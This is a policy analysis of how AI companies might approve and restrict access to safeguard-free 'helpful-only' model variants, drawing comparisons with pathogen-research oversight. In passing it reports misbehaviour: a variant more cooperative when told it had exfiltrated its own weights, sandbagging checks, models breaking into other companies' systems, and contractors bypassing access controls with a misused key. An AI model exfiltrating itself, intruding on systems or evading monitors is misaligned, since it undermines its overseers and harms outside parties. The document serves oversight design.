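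NIAID's role suggests that someone outside the testing team should check a sample of the cases the team judged harmless. Reviewers who see only the projects sent to them can't tell what they are missing. HHS could also have published more without naming reviewers or revealing experiments. AI companies could do the same by reporting how many model variants without safeguards they made, how many proposals they rejected and how many they changed.

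Enforcement is the hardest part of the pathogen system to transfer to AI. NIAID could change an experiment because it was paying for it. When Boston University paid for its own work, NIAID had much less influence over it, and GAO found that federal officials did not know how much privately funded research on enhanced pathogens was being done. The leading AI companies pay for most of their own tests, so no funding agency can control those tests by withholding money.

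## Deciding which models and tests need approval, and from whom

No outside funder can insist on a review, so an AI company has to write its own rule for which models and tests need one. Staff must be able to apply the rule before a test starts, using facts they already have. The rule also can't require a committee to approve every run of a model without safeguards, because there would be so many requests that the committee would soon stop reading them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) explains that the company makes a reduced-refusal variant each time it tests a production model, and also uses these variants for other work, such as producing training data for its filters.

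### What should trigger a review

A company's approval rule would miss something important if it were based only on the kind of variant, the model's measured capability, the tools and network the model can use, or the number of people using it.

| Trigger | Do staff know it before the test? | What it would catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of variant | Yes, if the labels are reliable | A helpful-only model in any field | An ordinary model with unusual abilities or powerful tools |
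| Measured capability | Only for earlier models | A model that has crossed a danger threshold | The first dangerous test of a new model |
| Tools and network | Yes, if the setup matches its description | A hacking agent with internet access | A chat model that gives advice on pathogens |
| Number of users | Usually | A variant that thousands of contractors can reach | One dishonest employee, or an agent working alone |

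The simplest trigger for approval is the kind of model variant. The precautions Anthropic set for outside testers after the 2026 incidents work this way. They don't apply to customers using models with safeguards, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). They also cover only hacking tests, so they don't apply to an evaluator using a helpful-only model for biology work.

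A rule like this depends on labels, which are often poor. Bowen and colleagues found that Anthropic had reported results from a "low-refusal" model without giving its refusal rate, and that models Meta had tested "without guardrails" still refused some requests. Even Anthropic's February report introduces its variant as a version of Opus 4.5, then assesses it under the heading of Opus 4.6. A company could avoid relying on labels by measuring refusals. It might give the test model and the public model the same 200 harmful requests, and count the test model as a variant if it refused at least 20 fewer. The tester would only need to record whether each model refused and could discard the answers.

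The amount of retraining would be a worse guide. Anthropic exempts very small "patch" training runs (less than 5% of the original fine-tuning computation) from a fresh alignment check, but only if it has good reason to expect no substantial change in the behaviours that matter. A company might make a helpful-only model with a run that small, even though the run's whole purpose is to change behaviour.

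OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets safeguards mainly by a model's measured capability. A model reaches the "High" level when it could significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, and "Critical" when it could create a new kind of threat. High capability requires strong safeguards before release and security controls during development. Critical capability requires safeguards during development even if OpenAI never plans to release the model. This approach puts the most effort into the most dangerous models, but it depends on tests that can still distinguish between models. Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research have saturated, as rud.is notes, so they can no longer show much about a more capable model.

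Tools and network access matter most in hacking tests. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes rules that depend on both these and the model's capability. OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning and all evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as its Sol model. Its strictest isolation rules cover all hacking-related work and any work with Astra or models built for hacking. Before the July incident, it mainly monitored internal products and the largest training runs, and some other runs with tools went unmonitored.

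A rule that requires approval for tests with internet access works only if testers describe the network correctly. In the incidents that Anthropic reported on July 30, 2026, an outside partner's test environment was supposed to be closed but had been misconfigured. Testers asked beforehand whether the model would have internet access would have honestly said no. In a separate incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported in August, its testers had deliberately connected the model to the internet, so their answer would have triggered the approval requirement.

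The number of users would have been a useful trigger for requiring approval on Anthropic's contractor platforms. According to The Next Web, about 50,000 people could use models there without the biological filters. Outside vendors had vetted these users, many without any screening that would stop even the less capable attackers Anthropic worries about. A limit of 100 users could have forced someone to review the arrangement, but only if the company's software had counted the users, because the people responsible did not know that the filters were off and so would not have applied for approval.

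It can also be a warning sign if very few staff can see what a model does. Anthropic says it would reconsider its case that its models are unlikely to commit sabotage if it discovered, for example, a high-risk use of a new model in which fewer than 25 technical staff had any meaningful view of what the model was doing.

Planned release is a poor trigger for requiring approval. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic has an internal model, Model 2, that appears more powerful than Mythos, and that the company does not intend to release it. A rule that covered only models planned for release would not apply to Model 2 or any variant made from it.

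The best rule would use several facts that staff can check before a test. A company could require a review whenever a test reduces refusals or filters, gives the model tools that might affect outside systems, or lets anyone outside the company use a variant. The higher the model's measured capability, the more senior the approver would have to be. For routine work, such as running standard benchmarks with the filters off and no tools, the company could give a standing approval and check a sample of the runs.

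### Predicting danger before measuring it

New models are tested because nobody knows how dangerous they are. If review starts only after a model crosses a danger threshold, the test that reveals the danger takes place without review.

This is roughly what happened with Astra. On the night of August 6, 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability, and it announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Much of the evidence came from evaluations over the previous few days. OpenAI then extended its monitoring to all use of Astra with tools, which could protect later tests but not the ones that had prompted the change.

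Forecasting from earlier models helps only while progress is steady. Suppose that each new model scores 5 to 10 points more than the last on a test of dangerous knowledge, that the latest scored 50, and that review begins at 70. The forecast for the next model is 55 to 60, so nobody reviews it. If that model instead makes three releases' worth of progress, it will score between 65 and 80, and could pass 70 without review. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes a jump of this kind from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, which he puts at several release cycles' worth of progress.

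The phrase "reasonably anticipated" caused the same difficulty in P3CO. OpenAI's phrase, "cannot rule out", is stricter because it also covers uncertain cases. If a company applied it before any testing, every new frontier model would qualify, because the company could rule out very little without results.

A company may be right to start by handling each new model as if it were dangerous. It could begin with harmless questions and refusal counts, then relax the rules as results came in, with approval for each stage based on the one before. These precautions take computation and time. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computation needed to run the models it monitors, and many of its research jobs were still on hold in mid-August while staff moved them to more secure systems. But a company can recover more easily from a few weeks' delay than from a model escaping during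 its first test.

Companies can also change the thresholds. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its main document on catastrophic risk, records that the company redefined its novel biological weapons threshold in May and its automated research threshold in July. Both changes may have been improvements. But thezvi expects companies to rewrite or get around a threshold when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. Thezvi also expects them to take precautions with an obviously risky model that stays just below a threshold, so the flexibility has some benefit. As a simple protection, companies could apply a looser threshold only to models they have not yet begun testing.

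### Who should approve

Choosing an approver means trading off independence against speed. The ratings in this table are rough, and a company could improve some of them by changing its own rules.

| Approver | Independence | Expertise | Speed | Power to stop the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test team | Low | High | Hours | Yes, but it wants the results |
| Separate internal board | Moderate | High, with the right members | Days | Yes, if the company grants it |
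| Directors or trust | Moderate to high | Limited on technical detail | Weeks | Depends on their legal powers |
| Outside evaluator | High, if it doesn't depend on the company | High in its own field | Weeks | None, unless a contract grants it |
| Government body | High | Varies | Weeks to months | Only where a law grants it |

The test team knows the most about the experiment and has the strongest reason to approve it. NIAID's staff were in a similar position when they decided which of their own projects to refer. At Anthropic, human reviewers sometimes dismissed automated warnings about faulty training environments as false alarms, which the company says kept flawed environments in use for too long. At the time, it was producing new environments faster than its systems could vet them. Those reviewers were not judging models without safeguards, but a team with a release date to meet would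 face much the same pressure.

The team should still be able to stop a test without asking anyone, because an approver who meets once a week can't act quickly enough. At OpenAI, a serious monitoring alert pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

A separate internal board is the obvious compromise, and OpenAI has something like one in its Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of leaders from different parts of the company. Under the Preparedness Framework, the group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board of directors oversees the decisions. Anthropic relies more on one person, the Responsible Scaling Officer, who approves relevant development and deployment decisions and decides with the chief executive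 whether the company's risk assessments are adequate.

In both companies, the people running the business can approve a test that a specialist opposes. Some executive has to be able to settle disputes, but a company could require that executive to send the directors written reasons for overruling the board.

Anthropic's management usually makes decisions before informing the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the directors and has no financial stake in the company. The board and the Trust must explicitly approve a Risk Report only when it relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models make Anthropic's own contribution to the risk small. A company could argue similarly that a stripped variant adds little danger because open models already exist. Such arguments are convenient for the company, so it makes sense to send them to someone more independent.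 However, the rule applies only to Anthropic's periodic Risk Reports, not to single variants. In April 2026 the Trust gained the power to request an outside review, but thezvi notes that the Trust did not use this power for the August report.

An outside evaluator can openly criticize a company's risk report and still have little effect on its decisions. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's February report with access to unpublished material. Anthropic had rated the risk from automated research as very low, but METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that the report did not adequately support that rating. METR could publish its disagreement, which matters, but it could not stop Anthropic from using the model. Under Anthropic's current policy, the formal outside review begins after the chief executive has approved the report,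 and reviewers have 30 days to comment.

Anthropic bars reviewers who have a financial interest in the company and avoids those who depend entirely on AI companies for their income. A rule for stripped models would also need to bar any organisation that wants a helpful-only model for its own tests from helping decide whether it can have one.

Government approval would be the most independent, but it is better suited to decisions that can wait. The new national board for pathogen research has up to 90 days to make a recommendation, and by then an AI company may have released the model and started on the next. A government body could more usefully approve a company's general procedure, receive notice of the most dangerous tests and inspect some of them afterwards.

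For most tests, a separate internal board seems best, provided it can refuse requests and the test team doesn't choose its members. An outside evaluator could check a sample of the board's decisions and of the cases the team judged too minor to submit. The directors should hear about refusals and overruled objections as well as approvals, because they would learn little about how the board works from approvals alone.

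### What the companies' frameworks cover

None of the three leading companies has published a clear procedure for approving a model variant stripped of its safeguards. Their frameworks cover model capabilities and release in more detail than who may remove safeguards for a test.

Anthropic's Risk Reports cover every model available to the public. They cover an internal model only if it might pose risks from misalignment or automated research that significantly exceed those of models in an earlier report. This includes, at least, any model that Anthropic uses for large-scale research without human involvement. If such a model appears between reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of recognising the risk. These rules would probably have covered Model 2. But they do not require Anthropic to report on an internal model because it could help with biological weapons, even though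 that is the main danger of a helpful-only model. Anthropic may include such a model voluntarily, as it did in February.

An earlier version of the policy came closer to a rule. In October 2024, Anthropic decided that its ASL-3 standard would require access controls and monitoring for safety testing, internal use and access for trusted users, instead of the intensive testing it required for public systems. It also described a plan to loosen safeguards for outside partners after checking their trustworthiness and the benefit of their work, which is still listed among the past updates in Anthropic (2026). The company rewrote the policy in February 2026. The current version does not mention test variants, but it recommends that, once AI can automate research, the whole industry should restrict what employees and contractors can do with internal tools that have fewer safeguards than public products.

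According to the February report, Anthropic does not "generally" use reduced-refusal models in Claude Code, its programming tool, or for ordinary advice, and does not otherwise give them opportunities for sabotage like those its main models may have. Anthropic also tested the variant's behaviour and found no clear sign of sandbagging, but the variant was significantly more cooperative when its instructions described it as having already copied its own weights out of the company. This is a good reason to keep such a model away from powerful tools, but "generally" allows exceptions, and Anthropic doesn't explain who approves them.

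OpenAI's framework has a different gap. A model with High hacking ability needs safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use. A model with High biological ability needs security controls, but needs safeguards against misuse only before external deployment. None of the thresholds depends on whether OpenAI has removed the model's refusals, and it is unclear whether a trial with 40 outside participants counts as external deployment. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praises the 2025 version for covering misalignment during internal use, but criticizes it for never stating how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work. OpenAI's August 2026 rules for monitoring and isolation are more specific, and the company plans to add them to the framework.

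Google DeepMind's framework sets danger thresholds called Critical Capability Levels. Version 3.0, quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), defines them as levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm "absent mitigation measures". The natural way to check whether a model has reached one is to test a version without safeguards, but the definition doesn't specify who must approve making that version.

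At a briefing in Washington on September 29, Alan Chan and Sam Manning of GovAI, an AI policy think tank, criticised how companies run such models (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*, *Fortune*). Chan said that models inside the companies had not necessarily been through much safety testing and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed". He thought that running models with "cyber safeguards off" was potentially a factor in some of the recent incidents, but did not point to a particular case. He also said that the tests companies publish before a release may not represent how they have used the model.

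Turning safeguards off is often the purpose of a test, so the more serious complaint is that companies didn't replace the ones they removed. OpenAI and Anthropic have acknowledged that their models were running without some of the usual safeguards when the models broke into other companies' systems, and Anthropic wrote that its earlier work on monitoring had missed evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. An approval form could address this by listing each safeguard the test removes and what will replace it.

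### What the law covers

Company frameworks became the basis for much of the law. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* traces their influence on California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. Gaps in the frameworks can become gaps in the law, because a regulator can't easily enforce a promise that a company never made.

The EU AI Act regulates companies that put general-purpose models on the European market, but it has two exclusions for research. Article 2(6) excludes models made and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on a model before the company puts it on the market or into service. A company could argue that a helpful-only model falls under the first exclusion because it will never be sold, or under the second because the tests come before release.

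There are good arguments on the other side. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce major risks from developing a model as well as from using it. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat a provider's later changes to a model as part of the same model's lifecycle, whether they come before or after release. On that reading, a helpful-only version of a model already on sale is still the same regulated model. The exclusion in Article 2(8) also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, though it is unclear whether a test counts as real-world testing when the model reaches the internet by accident.

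The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2, 2026, so it may have to settle the question. The exemption looks stronger for a new model that has never been on sale than for a stripped copy of a current product. Until the Commission or a court decides, a company would be unwise to rely on the exemption for either.

Companies can voluntarily follow the Act's Code of Practice to show that they meet their duties. The code, as quoted by METR, requires signatories to define measurable tiers of risk based on a model's capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. A draft of the code that Bowen and colleagues examined would also have had companies compare a model's risk with and without its safeguards. That would give companies another reason to test stripped models, but not a procedure for approving them.

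California's SB 53 covers internal use more explicitly. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and later fine-tuning counts towards the total, so a helpful-only version of a covered model is covered too. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use and how they review safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively themselves. They must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use.

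California's SB 53 leaves the details to the company. A trial with 16 people is probably not extensive use, and giving a model to an outsider mainly for evaluation does not count as deploying it. A company could obey the law with a framework that never mentioned helpful-only models. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, was amended to follow SB 53 closely and will probably leave the same choice to companies.

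In May, OpenAI (2026) announced a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit the California and EU rules. The document states that it depends on the computing thresholds in the law, whereas the Preparedness Framework does not. Someone deciding whether a test needs approval at OpenAI may therefore have to check both frameworks.

### One application, from request to decision

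In an invented example, a company plans to release a new model in ten weeks. Its biology team asks to use a helpful-only version in an uplift trial to find out how much the model would help people with an undergraduate degree in biology.

The team proposes 108 participants in three groups of 36. One group would have only the internet, another the ordinary model with its filters off, and the third the helpful-only model. Everyone would do two written tasks. The harmless task would be to plan laboratory work with a virus that can't infect people, and the sensitive task would be to plan how to obtain a known dangerous pathogen.

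The application needs review because it uses a model with reduced refusals and gives outsiders access to it. Nobody has measured the new model's ability yet, but the helpful-only version of its predecessor came close to the company's danger threshold. The company's rules therefore require approval from both its internal review board and its chief safety officer. The board has five voting members, including a biologist from outside the company. The head of the biology team presents the request but has no vote.

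Before the board meets, its secretary has two safety researchers run a small test. They give the ordinary model, with its filters off, 50 typical requests from each task. The model refuses 4 of the harmless requests and 31 of the sensitive ones.

The board then works through eight questions adapted from P3CO's criteria.

| Question | The board's answer |
|---|---|
| Is the test scientifically sound? | Yes, but it has more participants than it needs |
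| Could a real attacker get similar help? | Yes, with a good jailbreak or stolen weights |
| Could the result change a decision important enough to justify the risk? | Yes, it will decide how strict the public filters must be |
| Would a safer method answer the question equally well? | Yes for the harmless task, no for the sensitive one |
| Can the team run the test safely and respond quickly? | Not yet, because nobody is on call at weekends |
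| Will the team handle the results responsibly? | Yes, if it publishes scores and keeps the plans private |
| Can the board control the test until it ends? | Yes, once the board can turn off access itself |
| Is the test ethical? | Yes, if participants know what they will be asked to do and can leave |

The fourth question changes the design most. The ordinary model answers nearly all of the harmless requests, so the helpful-only model would add little to that task. The board removes the helpful-only model from it, much as NIAID funded parts of projects but not the experiments that created enhanced pathogens.

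The first question reduces the number of people. The team had chosen groups of 36 with a standard formula for comparing two averages:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

*n* is the number of people in each group, σ is the standard deviation of their scores, and δ is the smallest difference the team wants to detect. The two constants give a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size δ. The team expected a standard deviation of 15 percentage points and wanted to detect a difference of 10, which requires 36 people per group (35.3 rounded up). But it had also written that only a gain of 15 points or more would change the filters, and setting δ to 15 reduces the requirement to 16 people per group (15.7 rounded up). The smaller trial might miss a gain of 10 points, but by the team's own account that gain wouldn't affect the decision.

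One board member objects that 16 people is still too many for the sensitive task, and suggests that three specialists question the model and grade its plans instead. That would be safer, but it would measure how good the model's advice is, not whether a beginner can use it. The board votes four to one to keep the trial. It records the objection and sends it to the directors with the decision.

Nine days after the request, the board and the safety officer approve a smaller trial. Only 16 people, down from 36, will use the helpful-only model, and they will use it only for the sensitive task. The team can't start until it has someone on call at all hours and the board has tested that it can turn off access. If graders find a plan with no critical mistakes, the team must stop the trial and call the board's chair within an hour. The approval expires after eight weeks. If the team later wants to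 use the same model to audit another model, it will have to apply again.

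## Deciding who may use the model

In the invented trial, the board agreed that 16 participants could use a helpful-only model for one task. The company must still choose and vet these people, and decide what they and the staff working with them can access. A helpful-only model seldom refuses requests, so the company must rely on its choice of users for much of the protection that refusal training gives a public product.

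### Who needs the model

Most of the people involved in the trial don't need to talk to the model at all.

| Person | What they need | What they can do without | When access should end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | A chat window for the approved task | The weights, the settings, other people's chats | When they hand in their plan |
| Grader | The finished plans | The model | When the grading is done |
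| Engineer on call | The power to start and stop the service | The chats and the plans | When the approval expires |
| Board's secretary | The logs and an off switch | The weights | After the final review |

Security engineers call this principle *least privilege* because each person gets only the access the job requires. It also makes vetting easier, and the company can check 16 participants and a few staff much more thoroughly than it could check everyone connected with the project.

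A group can contain a few people who need a less protected model and many who don't. Anthropic uses workers on outside data platforms to choose between answers, evaluate safety and attack its models with adversarial prompts. For nearly a year, a single setting removed Anthropic's biological filters both for workers testing whether a model would refuse biology questions and for workers choosing the better of two emails. The testers may need the filters off, because the filters would otherwise block a question before the model could respond, but the workers comparing emails don't.

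### How pathogen laboratories check people and count samples

The Federal Select Agent Program follows a fixed order when it makes similar decisions about listed pathogens and toxins. A laboratory first registers with the CDC or the Department of Agriculture, stating which agents it will hold, where, and for what work. It also names a responsible official, who answers for the laboratory's compliance. The registration lasts up to three years.

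The FBI then checks each person who will have access. Federal law disqualifies several groups, including people convicted of a serious crime, users of illegal drugs and anyone involved with a terrorist organisation. Approval lasts up to three years. For the most dangerous agents, known as Tier 1, the laboratory must assess a person's suitability before granting access and continue to assess it afterwards.

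The laboratory keeps an inventory of the agents in long-term storage, recording where each came from, where it is and who has taken it out. It also records who enters the rooms, and keeps these records for three years. It can send a sample only to another registered laboratory, and only after the government approves the transfer.

Checks on individuals can miss a dangerous insider. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at an Army laboratory, sent the anthrax letters of 2001. Ivins died in 2008, before any trial, and a National Research Council committee later found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker was an experienced scientist with every permission he needed. Background checks cover past trouble, so the continuing assessment of people with access to Tier 1 agents matters because it can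 catch problems that develop later.

Much of this could work for helpful-only models. A company could register each variant, make one person responsible for it, and approve users one by one. No American agency keeps such a register of models, and none can run the FBI's check for an AI company, so the company would have to rely on identity checks, references and commercial background checks.

The inventory is harder to transfer, because weights are so easy to copy that the list may be incomplete. The company also needs to search its storage for unlisted copies. It can do this with a *hash*, a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents, which will match any exact copy whatever its name. A hash won't match a copy that someone has compressed or changed even slightly, so it is better at finding copies left through carelessness than copies hidden on purpose.

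### Eleven months without biological filters

Anthropic's largest known failure of access control was the absence of biological filters on its human-feedback platforms, which involved ordinary contract work rather than a dangerous-capability test. The Next Web, citing Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, says the gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic deployed its first models with these filters, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. The vast majority of these people could hold open-ended conversations rather than only rate fixed answers.

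A flag meant for internal use caused the problem. The flag also turned off logging, so reviewers received no warning and could not have found the problem through the normal review process.

Many vendors' screening couldn't have stopped what Anthropic calls CB-1 threat actors, people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, who want to make a known chemical or biological weapon. The Risk Report concedes in a footnote that before April 2026 such a person could probably have got hired at a vendor, and that a red-teaming job, in which workers try to make the model misbehave, would have been enough.

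After finding the gap, Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 5 every message people had sent during the period and told it to flag harmful biological content.

| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number | How many staff reportedly read |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams, using the same systems | 757 | None |
| Deliberate red-teaming exercises | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everything else | 62 | 62 |
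| Total | 1,197 | 92 |

The staff found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

The search makes widespread, open misuse unlikely, but it is much weaker evidence against misuse by one careful person. Anthropic thought an attacker was likely to get access through a red-teaming job, yet red-teaming transcripts were the ones its staff mostly left unread. If the 30 they read came from the 378 and none was harmful, as many as about 35 of the 378 could still have been harmful, at 95% confidence. An attacker in such a job could also have explained dangerous questions as part of the work.

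The short conversations are weaker evidence than they seem, because one person can have many of them. Workers averaged about 2,660 exchanges each, or roughly eight a day for eleven months. An attacker could have spread a project over dozens of short chats, none of which looked alarming. According to rud.is, Anthropic is moving towards keeping data for 30 days on its most capable models, because attacks that look harmless one request at a time can become visible across many.

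Anthropic also argues that serious help with a biological weapon takes sustained interaction over weeks. thezvi objects that a single conversation could be enough for someone stuck on only one or a few steps. Who is right depends on the user. A beginner probably needs weeks of help because they don't know what to ask next, but a trained biologist might need only one answer. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (September 2026) reported that Anthropic had blocked scientists whose use of Claude could have supported weapons development.

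The result also depends on how much harmful content Sonnet 5 misses. Anthropic could measure this by mixing a few hundred known harmful conversations with ordinary ones and counting how many the model flags. A clean result would be much stronger evidence if the model flagged 90% of them than if it flagged 50%.

Anthropic now considers other gaps of this kind more likely than it had thought. In its February report, it rated the risk from known biological and chemical weapons as very low without considering the human-feedback platforms. It has since raised its rating of that earlier risk to low.

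A simple weekly check could have found the gap much sooner. A program could test each route people use to reach a model by sending a request that the filters should block, then alert someone if the request got through or left no record. Routes that run without filters on purpose would fail the blocking test every time, which would give the company an up-to-date list of them. Logging should also have its own switch, so that turning off a filter for a good reason doesn't turn off the record of what it would have caught.

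### One malicious user in 100,000

The number of users matters even when nearly all of them are honest. Suppose that one person in 100,000 would use a model to plan a serious attack. The expected number of such people in a group is the size of the group multiplied by that rate:

50,000 × 1/100,000 = 0.5

50 × 1/100,000 = 0.0005

The larger group has about a 39% chance of containing at least one, while the smaller group has about a 0.05% chance, or one in 2,000.

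Reducing the number of users can therefore lower the risk more than screening them. A check that caught nine out of ten malicious people would lower the expected number of them among 50,000 users from 0.5 to 0.05, which is still 100 times the expected number among 50 unscreened users.

The calculation assumes that malicious people are spread evenly, which they aren't. Someone who wants a model without safeguards will look for a job or research programme that provides one. If people learned that a group of 50 had such access, malicious people might be far more common among its applicants than in the general population. Their share would have to reach one in 100 before the small group was as risky as the large one, so the small group is probably still safer, but by much less than a factor of 1,000.

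It also treats all malicious people as equally dangerous. The 50 users of a helpful-only model might be virologists, who could do far more with its answers than most of the 50,000 contractors. A company that picks specialists for a test gives access to fewer malicious people, but the ones it does admit are more capable.

The calculation also leaves out honest users whose accounts are stolen. If one account in 1,000 were stolen each year, the company should expect 50 stolen accounts among its 50,000 users, compared with an expected 0.5 malicious users. These rates are invented, but stolen logins are common enough that a company should plan for them as carefully as for dishonest staff.

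### The contractors who obtained a key

In April 2026, Anthropic learned from an outsider's tip that contractors at data-labelling vendors were misusing an *API key*, a string of characters that a program sends in place of a password. The contractors had exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to get the key.

The route stayed open for several weeks, including the two in which it led to Mythos Preview. The Next Web reports that Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. That was a fast response, but the weeks before the tip better show how well the controls worked. Anthropic's own monitoring had apparently not detected the problem.

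Press reports from the same month describe something similar. According to a Bloomberg source cited by SiliconANGLE (2026), members of an online forum had been using Mythos Preview regularly, though not for hacking. They reportedly gained access by using details from a data breach at Mercor, an AI recruiting and training company, together with the login of a member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. This may be the same incident, since the model, the month and the access through a vendor all match. But using a member's login may not be the same as exploiting a flaw to get a key, so there may have been two incidents.

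In either version, vetting the contractor would not have been enough, because the login or key worked for people and purposes that nobody had approved. A company can tie a key to one person's device and an approved network, and make it expire after a few hours, so that a copied key is useless almost everywhere else.

thezvi thinks it unlikely that the contractors worked on biological weapons and worries more about *distillation*, in which someone collects a model's answers and uses them to train another model. The copy might have some of the original's dangerous abilities without its safeguards. Here a plain limit on use would help. Anthropic's definition of a successful distillation attack starts at roughly 10,000 transcripts, according to rud.is. A trial participant might need a few hundred exchanges, so a cap of 1,000 would hardly ever get in the way, and one person would find it very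 hard to collect enough for a useful copy.

### Vetting customers for less restricted models

AI companies already have procedures for deciding which customers may use models with fewer safeguards. Anthropic exempts some users from its classifiers' restrictions on output. Its staff manually check whether each user's organisation is legitimate, whether it follows Anthropic's policies and how well it protects information. In August 2026, Mythos 5 was available only by invitation, through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for securing important software. Users can apply for access to its successor, Mythos 5.2.

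The *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives a fuller account of OpenAI's checks for a biology model, a version of GPT-5.5 with further training in the life sciences. OpenAI trained the model not to refuse sophisticated biology questions, although it should still refuse malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone make a weapon. OpenAI also chose not to run the automated monitors that would block unsafe answers as the model writes them, and relies mainly on choosing its customers.

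An applicant must have a legitimate scientific mission, a believable use for the model, proper oversight of its research and the ability to control who uses the model. OpenAI checks that a private applicant is a real business and complies with the law. Selected government bodies have a separate route for work such as biodefence and public health. After granting access, OpenAI watches for signs of misuse and for changes in the customer's purpose or users, and it can narrow or withdraw access.

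OpenAI also monitors its security customers. Rosalind has the same cyber safeguards as GPT-5.5, so a biologist who passes the checks doesn't get extra help with hacking. Removing safeguards in only one field is a good principle for test variants too, where the test allows it.

In all of these programmes, the company mainly examines an organisation. In OpenAI's programme, the organisation then decides which of its people get access. OpenAI requires customers to limit use to people with a real need, train them, and guard against dishonest insiders. Anthropic similarly depended on its vendors, and many didn't screen people properly. A research institute with its own biosafety staff is probably much better at screening people than a data-labelling firm, but OpenAI still can't be sure who is using the model. The Select Agent Program is stricter because the government approves each individual as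 well as the laboratory.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Only one case involved a Fable- or Mythos-class model, and that was illicit distillation. The rest involved weaker, more widely available Claude models. This is consistent with restricted access working, but it is limited evidence of how well the vetting would stop a determined applicant, because the report covers a selection of notable cases that Anthropic caught, and the stronger models had been on general sale for less than three months of the period.

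The customer checks are a minimum for a helpful-only model, because a malicious tester usually has no refusals to get past, while a malicious customer of Rosalind still faces the remaining ones. The company should therefore know the name of every user, not just the institution.

### How much outside evaluators should see

Outside evaluators have a strong claim to access, because a company that tests its own model has an interest in the result. They may also know things the company doesn't. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* credits government testers with expertise in intelligence analysis and threat modelling that Anthropic finds hard to match.

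Evaluators often get too little access, time and information to test a model well. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that two outside groups, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. An evaluator with only a few days has no time to fix a faulty test and run it again. One who can only use the public product also faces its refusals, and limits on the number of requests can leave too few results for reliable statistics. Most of these problems produce false negatives, in which the test misses a dangerous ability the model has. More time and information also reduce false positives, because the evaluator can check a surprising result.

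They propose three levels of access, which combine what an evaluator can do with the model and what the company tells them about it.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | *Black-box*: send requests and read the outputs | Minimal | A minor update, or a model with low risk |
| AL2 | *Grey-box*: also see some internal data, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible next words | Substantial | A significant jump in ability |
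| AL3 | *White-box*: full access to the internals, including the ability to train the model further | Comprehensive | A very large jump, or a release that depends on the result |

Charnock and colleagues believe these levels match three standards in the EU's Code of Practice, which calls for companies to give evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. The levels give both sides something definite to write into a contract.

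A contract should state the evaluator's level of access and the kind of model variant separately, because the level of access doesn't determine whether the model has safeguards. An evaluator with black-box access can send requests to a helpful-only model with the filters off, and one with white-box access could be studying the ordinary model. For most misuse tests, black-box access to a helpful-only model would be enough. Seeing the model's written reasoning also helps, because a tester can then often tell a disguised refusal from a real failure.

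White-box access matters more when the evaluator suspects that the model is hiding an ability, or wants to know what abilities an attacker could add by training it further. Training the model further to test this needs its own review.

Access to information can be as important as access to the model. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of the August report for METR using only Anthropic's internal version. Anthropic could redact any part of their review or veto its publication, but it redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. Reviewers who see only a company's report can judge whether its argument follows from its evidence, but they can't detect a badly run test that the company described as sound. METR expects better terms in future, after Anthropic announced changes to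 how it works with independent evaluators.

Giving evaluators more access carries risks. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a dishonest evaluator, who could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack. Evaluators can sometimes work out a model's size and structure from the probabilities it returns. Those who work for several companies may also unintentionally pass secrets between them.

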